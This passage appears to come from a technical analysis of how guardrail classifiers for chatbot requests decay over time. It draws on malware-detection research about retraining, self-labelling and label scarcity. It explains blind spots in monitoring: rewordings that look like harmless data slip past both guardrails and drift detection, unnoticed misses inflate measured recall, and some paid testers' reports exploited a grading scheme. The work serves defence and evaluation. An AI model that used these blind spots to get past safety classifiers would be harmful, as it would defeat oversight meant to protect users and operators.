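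Analysts usually label the apps the detector is least certain about. Chen and colleagues measured uncertainty differently. They trained a representation that puts apps from one malware family very close together, malware from different families fairly close, and harmless apps far from malware. An app is uncertain if its nearest labelled neighbours have conflicting labels. A new kind of malware often lands between the malware and the harmless apps, so it goes to the analyst.

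The table gives the share of malware missed, averaged over the test months, for this method and for a linear classifier that uses ordinary uncertainty. All false-positive rates were below 1%.

| Labels per month | Apps from 2012–2018, linear classifier | Apps from 2012–2018, new method | Apps from 2019–2021, linear classifier | Apps from 2019–2021, new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 48.8% | 27.7% |
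| 100 | 15.4% | 13.7% | 43.1% | 27.4% |
| 200 | 14.1% | 9.4% | 40.3% | 27.7% |
| 400 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 34.7% | 21.5% |

On the first collection, a detector without updates missed 38% of malware over the seven years. Fifty labels a month, about 1% of the apps that arrived, cut this to 15%, but halving the remaining misses took eight times as many labels. On the second collection, going from 50 to 200 labels a month made no difference to the new method, which still missed more than a fifth of malware with 400. The same method and number of labels restored most of the lost accuracy in one period and much less in the other. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the earlier evaluation work, also concludes that classifiers may not remain consistent over time even with retraining.

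Chen and colleagues also found that continuing to train the old model worked better than training a new one from scratch each month. They suspect this is because there were many old labels and few new ones, and continued training concentrates on the newest examples. Sangfor instead starts from the base model each time so that it can discard a bad update completely. But it adds thousands of synthetic samples per threat, so its new data are less scarce.

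Even 200 labels a month may be hard to sustain. *CITADEL* (2025) argues that long-term studies can't assume a steady supply of labels, and also uses unlabelled apps. The approach that needs the fewest human labels is to retrain the detector on its own predictions. Piet and colleagues did this every week, with human labels from the first month only. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the share of jailbreaks missed fell from 4% to 0.3%, as low as with human labels for all the earlier data.

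Self-labelling has a poor record with malware. Chen and colleagues describe an earlier detector, DroidEvolver, that updated itself on its own labels and soon got worse as it learned from its mistakes. Piet and colleagues explain that success depends on attacks changing slowly enough for the current detector to recognise most of the new ones. If an attack is completely new, the detector labels it harmless and then trains on that label.

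### Where the comparison with text requests breaks down

The malware figures probably can't predict how fast a guardrail decays, for several reasons.

Malware eventually gets a reliable label because antivirus companies examine the same file independently, and their verdicts tend to converge over the following months. Chen and colleagues relied on this in the experiments above, using the later verdict on each app in place of an analyst's label. Their simulated analysts therefore never made a mistake, unlike people who read disputed requests. A request to a chatbot is usually private, so no outside experts will ever examine it, and the operator has to pay for each label.

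A malware label also describes what a program does, whoever installs it, whereas the label of a request can depend on the sender's purpose.

Malware detectors may also be more brittle than language models. Many of them use a fixed list of features, such as the permissions that an app requests. Kamol and colleagues built their feature list only from 2013 apps, to avoid using information from the future, so their detector cannot use any permission or function introduced later. A guardrail built on a language model starts with some representation of almost any text, so one would expect it to decay more slowly.

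However, a malware author has to produce a working program and distribute it, while a blocked chatbot user can reword a sentence in seconds and learn at once whether it worked. Monthly updates were enough to keep the malware detector useful in the first collection, but they may be far too slow for a classifier that screens chatbot requests.

### Only attacks that someone notices get labels

Spam filters can get labels from recipients, who don't want spam and can mark it as such. Guardrails lack this source of labels because when one lets a harmful request through, the person who receives the answer is the one who asked for it, and has no reason to report it.

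The resulting gap in the labels makes a guardrail look better than it is. Let $R$ be its true recall, and suppose that reviewers label every harmful request that it blocks but notice only a share $q$ of the ones it misses. The recall they calculate is then

$$\frac{R}{R + q(1-R)}.$$

If a classifier's true recall is 60% and one in ten of its misses is noticed, its calculated recall is about 94%. If the developers then retrain it to catch all the noticed misses, recall on their labelled data rises to 100%, but true recall rises only to 64%.

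Each way of finding failures misses some of them. Sangfor's staff learn of new forms of harmful requests from customers, internal testers, research papers and security forums. They learn of new subjects mostly from customers, such as a bank that saw gambling requests getting through. Customers notice what matters to their business. The count of 14 threats closed out of 15 therefore includes only threats that someone reported or detected, and the test sets for the six threats come from the same process.

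To find subjects that no customer has named, Sangfor also measures how far each conversation is from its ten nearest training examples. It clusters the conversations that are farther away than about 99% of the training data, and staff review any cluster with at least 30 members. This can reveal a new subject that many people ask about. It will miss attacks that only a few people use, and rewordings that resemble harmless training data, which are the kind that evade a guardrail best.

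Active learning has a similar bias, because the analyst never sees attacks that the detector confidently classifies as harmless. In a case study by Chen and colleagues, selecting samples by ordinary uncertainty did not pick any from the malware family that was causing the most misses. Their own method did, and the detector recovered quickly. The choice of samples to label can therefore matter as much as their number.

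Paying testers encourages them to report successful attacks, but the payment rules also affect which attacks they submit. Anthropic paid about $95,000 for its first round of testing, and some of the best reports exploited the grading scheme. A classifier trained on those reports would learn as much about the test as about real misuse.

Piet and colleagues propose a second method, which detects attacks by their effect. It separates the framing of a suspicious request from its content, attaches the same framing to several questions known to be harmful, and checks whether a language model answers them. The method needs no labels and found some new kinds of attack that the retrained detector had missed. But at a false-positive rate of 1%, it missed 4.1% of jailbreaks overall, compared with 0.2% for the retrained detector. It also detects only framings that work for many questions, so it would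 miss a single harmful question reworded to look innocent. Piet and colleagues suggest using it to flag possible new attacks for human analysts.

That leaves random review of the allowed requests, which takes many labels. In the first example of 100,000 requests, about 99,000 were allowed. Of these, 10 were harmful if recall is 90%, and 40 if it is 60%. Reviewers who read 10,000 allowed requests would find one harmful request on average in the first case and four in the second. Finding two is about equally likely in both cases, so after 10,000 labels the operator may still not know whether recall is 90% or 60%.
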